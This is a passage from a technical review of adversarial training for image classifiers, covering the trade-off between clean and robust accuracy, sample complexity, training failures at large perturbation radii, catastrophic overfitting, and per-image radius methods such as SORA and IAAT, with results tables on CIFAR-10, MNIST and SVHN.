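A perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change the sign of the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1. Of these two classifiers, the average is more accurate under attack only up to a radius of about 0.014. Training that switches to the strong feature at that radius loses five percentage points of clean accuracy. Photographs presumably contain features of many strengths, so a growing radius would make them unusable one after another, and clean accuracy would fall gradually.

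Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this task has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against an ℓ∞ attack of radius 2η or more. For example, when p = 0.95, a classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) has at most 19% robust accuracy.

Clean accuracy falls because attacked examples of one class look like clean examples of the other. Suppose an example has label +1 and a correct strong feature. An attack of radius 2η gives its weak features a mean of −η. A clean example with label −1 and an incorrect strong feature has the same distribution, so the classifier has to treat the two alike. Clean examples with an incorrect strong feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it can get at most a fifth of the matching attacked examples right. Those matching examples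 make up 95% of the attacked data, so the ones it gets right are at most 19% of that data.

At 96% clean accuracy, the cap on robust accuracy rises to 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the cap is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches both figures. More data would not raise these caps, because the theorem covers every classifier, including one built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

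The theorem shows that such a conflict can exist, but not that it exists in photographs. Tsipras and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. These results fit the theoretical model well, although MNIST is much easier to classify than photographs.

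*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also compares feature strength with the radius, in a theoretical analysis of training examples that are hard to classify. If the strength of their features is below ε, adding more of them to adversarial training raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy.

### Ordinary errors and boundary errors

Zhang and colleagues derived TRADES from an exact split of the robust error:

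robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The ordinary error counts mistakes on clean inputs, and the boundary error counts correctly classified inputs within ε of the decision boundary. Moving the boundary away from the data reduces the boundary error, but may put some clean inputs on the wrong side.

In the TRADES paper's example of a conflict between clean and robust accuracy, stripes of width ε with alternating labels cover the interval from 0 to 1. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the points, but it has no boundary, so its robust error is also 50%. Because its prediction never changes under attack, some researchers see the real trade-off as one between clean accuracy and stability under perturbation. In this example, TRADES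 approaches the first classifier as its regularization weight λ falls to zero and the second as λ grows.

The 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks of Zhang and colleagues show the same exchange. These figures follow from their clean and robust accuracies at a radius of 0.031:

| Weight λ | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
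| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 removed 22 points of boundary error and added 4 points of ordinary error. Raising it from 1 to 5 removed 11 points and added 5, which is much more ordinary error for each point of boundary error removed. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, raising λ from 0.1 to 5 added only a quarter of a point of ordinary error.

The split holds for any classifier and any data, so it can't by itself explain why clean accuracy falls. In the striped example, lowering one error raises the other because the stripes are as narrow as the radius. If gaps of at least 2ε separated the classes, a boundary in the middle of each gap would make both errors zero.

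### Whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured those gaps in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image from another class in ℓ∞ distance. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (images from a subset of the ImageNet classes). The last column below is half the smallest such distance between training images.

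| Dataset | Attack radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Largest radius the gap allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) |

After Yang and colleagues removed a handful of noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, all the distances between images from different classes exceeded twice the attack radius. They then proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r. It assigns each input to the nearest class. A clean input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. An attack of size r can change each distance by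 at most r, so the input's own class remains at least as near as any other.

Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification. They objected that the task used by Tsipras and colleagues has no gap between classes, because normal distributions are unbounded and therefore overlap. They added that the theorem for that task requires an attack at least as large as the distance between the class means, whereas the usual attacks on images are much smaller than the measured gaps between image classes.

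A finite sample from the Tsipras task would also pass the separation test, even though no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new examples from that task. With 10,000 weak features, two examples differ by random noise in each one, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest of those differences. Among 50,000 examples, even the closest pair from opposite classes would typically be more than 4 apart, around 70 times the attack radius of 0.06. Gaps between the available images therefore do not show whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust on new ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured the datasets and not the underlying distributions, though they still expected high accuracy and robustness to be possible on the test sets.

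Human vision seems to offer a more direct argument that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers choose perturbations people can hardly see, so a human is already both. A fair answer from Tsipras and colleagues is that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. A network that loses those features might then fall back towards human accuracy.

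Recent theory bounds the loss of clean accuracy without assuming a gap between the classes. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies two-class problems in which the classifier may divide the input space in any way. It compares the best decision boundary on clean data with the best one under attacks of radius ε. The distance between them is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the clean boundary is smooth.

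A small shift in the decision boundary lowers clean accuracy only slightly, because both classes are almost equally likely near the boundary. Under the conditions of the theorem, a shift of t reduces accuracy by at most about t², so for a smooth boundary the drop in accuracy grows no faster than ε². This is consistent with the Tsipras theorem, whose attack is large enough to reverse the weak features. The constant in the bound depends on the data distribution, so the bound doesn't give a numerical estimate for photographs. The version for finite data is even less practical, since it needs more than (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples for inputs of dimension d, a number with thousands of digits for CIFAR-10 at the usual radius.

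Morris and colleagues contrasted their result with a theorem by Nakkiran, who constructed a task in which linear classifiers cannot be both accurate and robust. Nakkiran attributed this conflict to the classifiers being too simple, so network size would be part of the explanation.

Clean accuracy can remain lower even with a flexible classifier and unlimited data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified transformer that learns to classify from examples in its input. It proves that, for data from two normal distributions, adversarial training at any positive radius lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with infinite data, except in a one-dimensional special case. This is probably because the attack changes which direction in the data best separates the classes, and one-dimensional data has only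 one direction.

### Too few training examples

Existing robust networks fall well short of what is possible in principle on new images. Yang and colleagues measured two things to find out why. One was the local Lipschitz constant, the most that a network's output changes per unit of change in the input near an image. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 426 after ordinary training, 26 after plain adversarial training and 13 after TRADES with λ = 6. The two robust training methods therefore make networks smoother, as robustness requires.

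The other measurement, the gap between training and test accuracy, was much worse. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the figures were about 93% and 44%. Yang and colleagues therefore suspected poor generalization and tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with λ = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy, so it is at best a partial remedy.

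Robust classification may need more examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for two classes, each drawn from a spherical normal distribution in d dimensions. The class centres are θ and −θ, with coordinates of size about 1, and the noise has a variance of about √d. A single example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% clean error. For radii ε up to 1/4, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for 1% robust error. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing under attack.

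The proof uses the learner's best estimate of θ after n examples, whose coordinates have typical size √(n/(√d + n)). If no coordinate exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from an input, which leaves nothing the learner could use to tell the classes apart. For small n, the typical coordinate reaches ε when n is about ε²√d, so doubling the radius quadruples the number of examples needed.

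In experiments on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, Schmidt and colleagues found that clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. The amount of data needed also depends on the kind of image. For binary data, they prove that one example is again enough if the classifier first applies a threshold to each value. Adding thresholds to a network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed on the nearly black-and-white images of MNIST, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

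This theory explains low robust accuracy, but not why clean accuracy should fall when the network is trained on the same images plus altered copies with correct labels. Raghunathan and colleagues found that one reason is how a learner chooses among solutions that fit the data equally well.

Suppose the true output is x·θ with θ = (1, 0, 1), and the learner picks the weights with the smallest Euclidean norm that fit its data. From the single example (0, 0, 1), it learns the weights (0, 0, 1), which are wrong only in the first place. Adding the example (1, 1, 0), correctly labelled 1, forces the first two weights to sum to 1, and the smallest-norm choice is 0.5 each. The first weight has improved, but the second, which was right, is now wrong. If the inputs have variance 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75. Once the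 examples span every direction, the weights are exactly right and the error is zero.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had instead found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when data were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when data were plentiful. Concurrent theory by Min and others, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, may reconcile these results. In that theory, the clean-accuracy gap for weak attacks first grows with more data, then shrinks and disappears in the limit, but it never disappears for attacks strong enough to change the true label. The two sets of experiments could therefore show different parts of the same curve, although neither establishes this.

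### How far extra images narrow the gap

If clean accuracy falls because there is too little data, more images should raise both clean and robust accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues tested this with 500,000 unlabelled images. In their method, robust self-training, an ordinary network first labels the extra images, and a second network then trains adversarially on both the original and extra images. They proved that this never increases the clean error in noiseless linear regression. With a WRN-28-10 at a radius of 8/255, robust self-training reached 91.8% accuracy on clean images and 58.5% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for plain adversarial training.

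Ordinary training reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images without the extra data and 96.4% with it. The extra data narrowed the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training from 7.9 points to 4.6.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) took this further with generated images in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, on only the CIFAR-10 training images and used its output in TRADES. The table gives their results for WRN-70-16 at a radius of 8/255. The first row is an earlier result by Gowal and colleagues for the same architecture.

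| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 5 million | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Training length also increases down the table, from 200 to 2,000 epochs, so the gains are not due to the images alone. Still, both clean and robust accuracy rise at every step, which would not happen if the trade-off between them were fixed. Clean accuracy rose 6.7 points with the first million images and 1.3 points with the next 49 million, while robust accuracy rose 8.4 and then 5.2 points.

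*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also trained the classifier to produce internal features similar to the diffusion model's. With 50 million generated images and a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, this raised clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 72.03%. A WRN-28-10 reaches about the same clean accuracy with ordinary training, though an ordinarily trained transformer given the same images and diffusion features would probably do better.

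Their most informative result used no generated images. Adding only the diffusion features to a WRN-34-10 raised clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the classifier gained no new photographs in either experiment. Much of the loss in clean accuracy must therefore come from how adversarial training uses its data, and not only from how little data there is. It is less clear why even the best of these networks still loses 23 points of accuracy under attack. The cause could be weak features, too few real images or the limits of the training method.

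### Perturbations that leave the data manifold

Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Many researchers picture this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A perturbation then has a tangential component, which runs along the surface, and a normal component, which points away from it. Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, argue that training on perturbations with a large normal component distorts the decision boundary to fit inputs that never occur, which makes the model less accurate on real images.

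They estimated the surface around each CIFAR-10 image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it. Slightly changing each of those numbers gives the directions along the surface. They then attacked an ordinarily trained network and measured the angle between each perturbation and the surface. The angles ranged from 57 to 81 degrees, with a mean of 74. At 74 degrees, the tangential part is only 28% as long as the whole perturbation. However, in a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random direction also points mostly away from any low-dimensional surface, so the angles alone do not show that attacks favor the normal direction.

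Yi and colleagues also found that the network's loss was higher on batches whose perturbations had smaller tangential parts. Their training method uses adversarial examples for the half of each batch with the largest tangential parts and clean images for the rest. They report higher clean accuracy without a loss of robustness. Replacing half the adversarial examples with clean images would probably raise clean accuracy whichever half was replaced, so the preserved robustness is the more interesting result. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence for a shortage of data.

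### Predictions for a larger radius

Most of these explanations can be true at once. The split into ordinary and boundary errors is compatible with all the others, and weak features can result from scarce data, since a small sample contains chance correlations that a network may learn. The explanations mainly differ on whether clean accuracy would still fall with unlimited data and ideal training.

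| Explanation | As the radius grows | As data grow |
|---|---|---|
| Weak features | Clean accuracy falls as the radius passes the strength of more features | The loss remains, except for features that came from chance |
| Classes close together | No loss is necessary up to half the distance between classes; beyond that, conflicts appear | The loss remains |
| Too few examples | The number of examples needed grows roughly as ε² | The loss shrinks |
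| Perturbations off the manifold | The normal part grows, and with it the distortion of the boundary | No definite prediction |

On CIFAR-10, images of different classes are too far apart for conflicts between them to explain the loss of clean accuracy at the usual radii. In the single-step experiments of de Jorge and colleagues, GradAlign lost over 20 points of clean accuracy as the training radius rose from 8/255 to 16/255. Both radii are well below 27/255, the limit set by the measured distances between classes. On SVHN, the same increase would cross the limit of 12/255, making some conflict between the closest images unavoidable.

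Schmidt and colleagues proved their quadratic rule for data much simpler than photographs, so it is a rough guide here at best. If it did carry over, doubling the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 would require four times as many images to reach the same robust accuracy.

In the linear model of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, clean accuracy can fall, rise and fall again as the ℓ∞ radius grows, so training at only two or three radii may not show the shape of the curve.

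## Training at large radii: failures, gradual schedules and per-image radii

At radii well above the customary ones, adversarial training can fail completely. The network may never learn to do more than predict the same class for every image, or it may resist the attack used in training but have no resistance to a stronger one. Much of this trouble comes from the training procedure rather than the images, so changing the procedure can raise the radius at which these failures begin.

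### Why training stalls at a constant answer

The linear classifier from the first section shows how a large radius can make a constant output optimal. For the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.4), w·x can never exceed 0.6‖w‖₁, so an ℓ∞ attack with a radius above 0.6 makes the margin negative and the loss greater than log 2 for any nonzero weights. Zero weights give a margin of zero and a loss of log 2, so they are optimal, and the classifier's output no longer depends on its input. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that linear classifiers with more than two classes have the same problem. With K classes, the loss at zero weights is log K at every radius, while the worst-case loss at other weights rises with the radius until zero weights are optimal.

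The theorem does not cover deep networks, but they start training close to a constant answer. With random weights, Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had an average loss of 2.3034 without an attack and 2.3071 under an attack of radius 8/255, both close to log K, which is 2.3026 for ten classes. During the first 2,000 weight updates of their 18-layer networks, larger radii led to smaller gradients, the weights moved away from their starting values more slowly, and the training error took longer to fall. This trend probably continues at 16/255, but their CIFAR-10 experiments stop at 8/255 and so do not show that training fails at the larger radius.

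A network can also get permanently stuck if every neuron in a layer outputs zero for every training image, because no gradient then reaches the earlier layers and the later layers always receive the same input. Most image networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Perturbations don't affect a neuron that always outputs zero, so adversarial training tends to produce more of these neurons. Liu and colleagues found that networks usually get stuck this way when they are narrow and the radius is large. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, small networks with 4 and 8 channels in their two convolutional layers, or 8 and 16, failed to converge. Mądry and colleagues had also seen small networks learn to give the same answer for every image. But Liu and colleagues got their narrow networks to converge by raising the radius gradually, so a lack of capacity cannot fully explain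 the failures.

### Jumps in the gradient and sharper minima

A large radius also makes the loss surface rougher. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight θ, a single input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)), which is low when θ is very negative. An attacker with radius ε moves x to 1 + ε if θ is positive and to 1 − ε if θ is negative. The slope of the worst-case loss therefore jumps at θ = 0:

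| Radius ε | Slope just below θ = 0 | Slope just above θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

At a radius of 0.6, gradient descent still moves θ below zero, though more slowly than without an attack, because the loss keeps falling in that direction. At a radius of 1.2, the slope changes sign, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the model gives the same output for every input.

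In a deep network, a similar jump occurs whenever a tiny change in the weights moves the worst perturbation to a different part of the ball. Two points in the ball can be up to 2ε apart, so the largest possible jump grows in proportion to the radius. Liu and colleagues proved that, under standard smoothness assumptions, gradient descent may then never settle at a point where the gradient is zero. In their experiments, the gradients were almost zero in the last 2,000 updates of ordinary training but stayed large in adversarial training, and were larger at larger radii.

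The networks also ended up in sharper minima. Liu and colleagues estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights), which measure how steeply the loss curves, and found that all of them tended to grow with the radius. Shifting the weights slightly along the most curved direction changed the adversarial perturbations a great deal and sharply raised the error, while a shift in a random direction had little effect on either. Researchers often associate sharp minima with poor accuracy on new data, but the link is disputed because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make a minimum sharper without changing what the network computes. The measurements are better evidence that large radii make training hard to optimize than that they harm generalization.

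### Raising the radius during training

If a small radius gives a better start, one remedy is to begin there. Liu and colleagues set the radius at epoch d of a training period of D epochs to

ε(d) = min( ε_target, ε_max · d/D )

or to a version that follows a cosine curve instead of a straight line. For CIFAR-10 they used a target of 8/255 and an ε_max of 16/255, so the radius rose from zero to 8/255 over the first half of the period and then stayed there. The table compares this warm-up with a constant radius. Robust accuracy here is the lowest result from five attacks: two versions of PGD, the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack, and Square Attack.

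| Network and radius | Schedule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST, 0.4 | Constant | 98.4% | 80.4% |
| | Cosine | 98.9% | 83.2% |
| | Linear | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Constant | 71.8% | 41.4% |
| | Cosine | 74.9% | 41.1% |
| | Linear | 76.4% | 41.6% |
| 18-layer residual network, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Constant | 81.4% | 42.7% |
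| | Cosine | 81.6% | 43.8% |
| | Linear | 81.5% | 44.3% |

Gradually increasing the radius helped the VGG network (a convolutional design without residual connections) mostly on clean images and the residual network mostly under attack. On MNIST, it also worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant radius did. Gradually increasing the learning rate instead, with a constant radius, did not have the same effect, and some of those runs failed to converge.

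Liu and colleagues raised the residual network's robust accuracy to about 49%, also with a constant radius, by restarting the schedule twice and averaging the predictions of the three networks saved along the way. The gain came almost entirely from combining three networks, which also triples the computation needed for each prediction.

On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy more than any of the gradient-based attacks, which is one sign of gradient masking. The constant schedule had the lowest robust accuracy with or without Square Attack, but testing with PGD alone would have given it a robust accuracy of at least 89%.

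### Starting from a network that is already robust

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) found that adversarial training from random weights failed at large radii. On MNIST, the training loss did not fall once the radius exceeded about 0.35, and they saw the same problem on CIFAR-10. Changing the architecture, optimizer, learning rate or attack settings, or starting from an ordinarily trained network, made little difference.

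Their remedy was to train a network in the usual way at 8/255 (0.3 on MNIST), and then for just five more epochs at the larger radius. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a 50-layer residual network against a 200-step PGD attack.

| Training radius | Clean | Tested at 8/255 | Tested at 16/255 | Tested at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
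| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Five epochs at 16/255 raised robust accuracy at that radius by 14 points and lowered clean accuracy by 12. The network trained at 32/255 is hardly usable. It misclassifies two thirds of clean images, and its 16% accuracy under attack is only slightly better than the 10% from always predicting the same class. Some loss is unavoidable at 32/255, because the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes can only be classified robustly at radii up to 27/255, but few images are that close together.

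To see why the initial weights matter, Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the loss along a straight line from them to the final weights. When the initial weights were random, the curve was convex at small radii but became non-convex as the radius grew, so gradient descent could no longer simply follow it down. The curve stayed close to convex even at the larger radius when training started from weights that were already robust.

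They also tried raising the radius gradually. On MNIST, adding 0.01 per epoch gave 91% accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.4, compared with 90% for the two-stage method and 15% for a network trained at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, none of their gradual schedules produced good robust accuracy on test images. Liu and colleagues' schedules worked on CIFAR-10, but only up to 8/255, where a constant radius also works. These results give little reason to think that raising the radius gradually is enough to make training work at 16/255.

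Training from random weights at 16/255 can work, however. De Jorge and colleagues trained 18-layer networks this way, using both N-FGSM and ten-step PGD, and got useful robust accuracy. They used a cyclic learning rate, while Shaeiri and colleagues started at a high rate and cut it in steps. That may explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues found that training at large radii is sensitive to the learning rate, but none of these papers tested this directly.

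Shaeiri and colleagues also showed that a weak attack can overstate robustness at these radii. Their MNIST network trained at 0.5 kept 80% accuracy under the PGD attack used in training, although the gray-image limit puts the true figure not much above 10% at most. Using more, smaller steps lowered the measured accuracy to 30%, and following the actual gradient instead of its sign lowered it to between 14% and 20%. The same tests did not significantly lower the accuracy of the network trained at 0.4. For CIFAR-10, Shaeiri and colleagues thought stronger attacks unnecessary because the accuracies were already low. This argument is weak, and AutoAttack could well lower the 32% accuracy at 16/255.

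### Perturbations that change what a person sees

Training a network to keep its answer everywhere inside a ball of radius 16/255 may be the wrong aim for some images, because an attack of that size can change what the picture shows. If all the values in an image lie within a range of 32/255, the attack can turn it into a single flat colour. The gray-image limit, which covers every image at radius 0.5, therefore applies to low-contrast images at much smaller radii.

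*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) builds a method called Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training on this observation. It treats a person as an "oracle" whose label is correct even for a perturbed image. Plain adversarial training uses the original label for every perturbed image, so when a perturbation changes the oracle's label, the network is trained to predict a different class from the one a person would choose. Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training handles these perturbations differently from those that leave the oracle's label unchanged, for which the network should keep its prediction.

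The paper reports better results than plain adversarial training, TRADES and AWP (a method that also perturbs the weights during training) at 16/255, and better results at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The advantage remained with a WRN-34-10. The paper also relates an image's contrast to whether an attack within a given radius can change the oracle's label, and uses this to design fairer tests. If robust accuracy at 16/255 counts every changed prediction as an error, it includes low-contrast images whose label a person would also change, so it understates how well a network can do by human standards.

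### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training fails in another way, called catastrophic overfitting. Training looks normal for several epochs. Then, often within a single epoch, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM jumps, sometimes above the accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the failure. When de Jorge and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with FGSM at 4/255 and 6/255, both classified 48.5% of clean images correctly, but accuracy under PGD was 25.9% for the network trained at 4/255 and 0.1% for the one trained at 6/255.

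*SORA* gives a helpful picture of what goes wrong. The paper compares an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network that collapsed during FGSM training at 8/255 with one trained on ten-step PGD at the same radius:

| Test radius | Collapsed network, FGSM | Collapsed network, PGD | PGD-trained network, FGSM | PGD-trained network, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.2% | 0.2% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| 5/255 | 91.3% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 63.1% |
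| 9/255 | 58.1% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 45.9% |
| 13/255 | 49.3% | 0.1% | 40.7% | 30.3% |

The collapsed network does far better against an FGSM step of 5/255 than against one of 3/255, which would be impossible if FGSM found the worst perturbation within each radius. FGSM always takes a step of the same length, so training lowers the loss at the end of that step but not at the points in between. The loss can then peak partway along the step, and PGD finds that peak. *SORA* calls this "epsilon overfitting".

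This explains why the collapse comes sooner at larger radii. A single step finds the worst perturbation only where the loss is close to linear, as it usually is within a small radius. A longer step leaves more room for the loss to peak between the clean image and the perturbed image the network trains on. More steps help only if they are short enough. De Jorge and colleagues found that even two-step PGD, with each step half the radius, collapsed at larger radii.

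Random noise is the protection that takes the least computation, but the amount has to match the attack. In de Jorge and colleagues' tests at 8/255, noise of up to ε per value was enough for a step of 1.25ε, which gave 49.7% robust accuracy. With the same noise and a step of 1.5ε, robust accuracy was zero. Larger steps without noise never helped. The amount of noise needed also depends on the network. Noise of 2ε was enough for an 18-layer network at every CIFAR-10 radius, but a WRN-28-10 at 16/255 needed 4ε. GradAlign, which takes three times as much computation as FGSM, was harder to adapt to the wider network. On SVHN at 6/255 and above, de Jorge and colleagues could not find a setting that worked, and some runs produced networks that gave nearly the same answer for every input.

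The method proposed in *SORA* adjusts the step to the curvature of the loss. It works as follows.

1. Add random noise of up to ε to each value and compute the gradient g there.
2. Move each value in the direction that raises the loss, by a random amount between 0 and α*.
3. Train on the result, and keep the gradient g′ with respect to the altered image, which the weight update yields at almost no extra cost.
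4. Compute the ratio sign(g)·g′/‖g‖₁, which equals 1 if the gradient has not changed, and update its running average v.
5. Set α* for the next batch to 0.02/(1 − v), but never above 2ε.

When the loss is nearly linear, v is close to 1 and the step reaches its maximum. When the loss curves, the gradient at the end of the step no longer matches the one at the start, so v falls and the step shrinks. The method does not project the perturbation back into the ball, so a training image can differ from the original by up to 3ε, as in N-FGSM.

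At 8/255, the step shrinks only if v drops below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10 this happened in only a few early batches, so the adaptive rule had almost no effect and the protection must have come from the noise and the variable step. The rule matters more on PathMNIST, a set of small colorectal tissue images, where removing it lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Training on the same images at 8/255 gave 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack with N-FGSM and 35.5% with SORA. A radius that is safe for single-step training on CIFAR-10 can therefore be too large for other images.

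The paper also reports results for four single-step methods trained on CIFAR-10 at four radii. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD, in per cent.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.6 / 61.5 | 87.3 / 41.9 | 86.9 / 12.1 | 83.9 / 8.9 |
| MultiGrad | 87.6 / 66.5 | 80.6 / 43.3 | 73.5 / 36.7 | 74.9 / 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 87.4 / 66.4 | 79.1 / 48.7 | 69.4 / 37.5 | 61.2 / 29.2 |
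| SORA | 87.9 / 66.9 | 79.9 / 48.6 | 72.2 / 37.3 | 67.7 / 27.1 |

The test radius almost certainly equals the training radius in each column. The paper's SORA network trained at 8/255 scores 69.0% when tested at 3/255 and 62.7% at 5/255. The network trained at 4/255 scores 66.9%, which fits a test at 4/255 but would be far too high for one at 8/255.

ATAS, which sets a separate step size for each image, did badly at 12/255 and above, and its results there varied by several points between runs. MultiGrad, which computes gradients at several random points, held up at 12/255 but collapsed at 16/255. SORA and N-FGSM did not collapse at any radius tested. At 16/255, SORA had 6.5 points more clean accuracy than N-FGSM but 2.1 points less robust accuracy, so neither was better on both measures. Ten-step PGD also overstates robustness at this radius. De Jorge and colleagues' own N-FGSM networks scored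 only 19.0% at 16/255 under AutoAttack.

### A separate radius for each image

All these methods give every image the same radius. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) argued in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* that no single radius suits a whole dataset. They showed a CIFAR-10 bird that starts to look like a deer after a perturbation of at most 16/255, and a deer that still looks like a deer after a perturbation with the same limit. Training the network to predict "bird" for every image within that radius of the bird would make it misclassify real deer that look similar, while the deer image could tolerate a radius larger than 8/255.

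This can be true even though Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are at least 54/255 apart. They measured distances between images in the dataset, while Balaji and colleagues were concerned with images of deer that are not in it. The evidence from Balaji and colleagues is a set of perturbed pictures judged by eye, which is suggestive but gives little indication of how many images are affected.

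Their method, IAAT, stores a radius for each training image and updates it once per epoch. Suppose an image's radius is 8, in 255ths.

1. Attack the image with PGD at a slightly larger radius, 8 + 1.9 = 9.9. If the network still classifies it correctly, the proposed radius is 9.9.
2. If not, attack it at 8. If the network classifies it correctly, the proposed radius stays at 8.
3. If that fails too, the proposed radius is 8 − 1.9 = 6.1.
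4. Move the stored radius a tenth of the way to the proposed one, so that it becomes 8.19, 8 or 7.81.
5. Attack the image at the new radius and train on the result. If the network misclassifies the clean image, train on the clean image instead.

A radius can change by at most 0.19/255 per epoch. The wide network trained for 110 epochs, the first ten at a fixed radius of 8/255, so no image could end much above 27/255. The fixed period is needed because almost every attack succeeds against a network with random weights, which would shrink all the radii at once. Choosing the radius also takes up to two extra PGD attacks per image, so the method takes considerably more computation than plain adversarial training.

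The average radius settled near 11/255, above the usual 8/255, and the spread widened during training. Many images with small radii were also ambiguous to people. The table compares IAAT with plain adversarial training at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Network and data | Fixed radius | IAAT |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 83.2% / 42.4% | 87.3% / 41.2% |
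| WRN-32-10, CIFAR-10 | 86.9% / 44.8% | 91.3% / 46.5% |
| 18-layer network, CIFAR-100 | 55.1% / 19.9% | 63.9% / 17.1% |
| WRN-32-10, CIFAR-100 | 59.6% / 25.5% | 68.8% / 24.4% |

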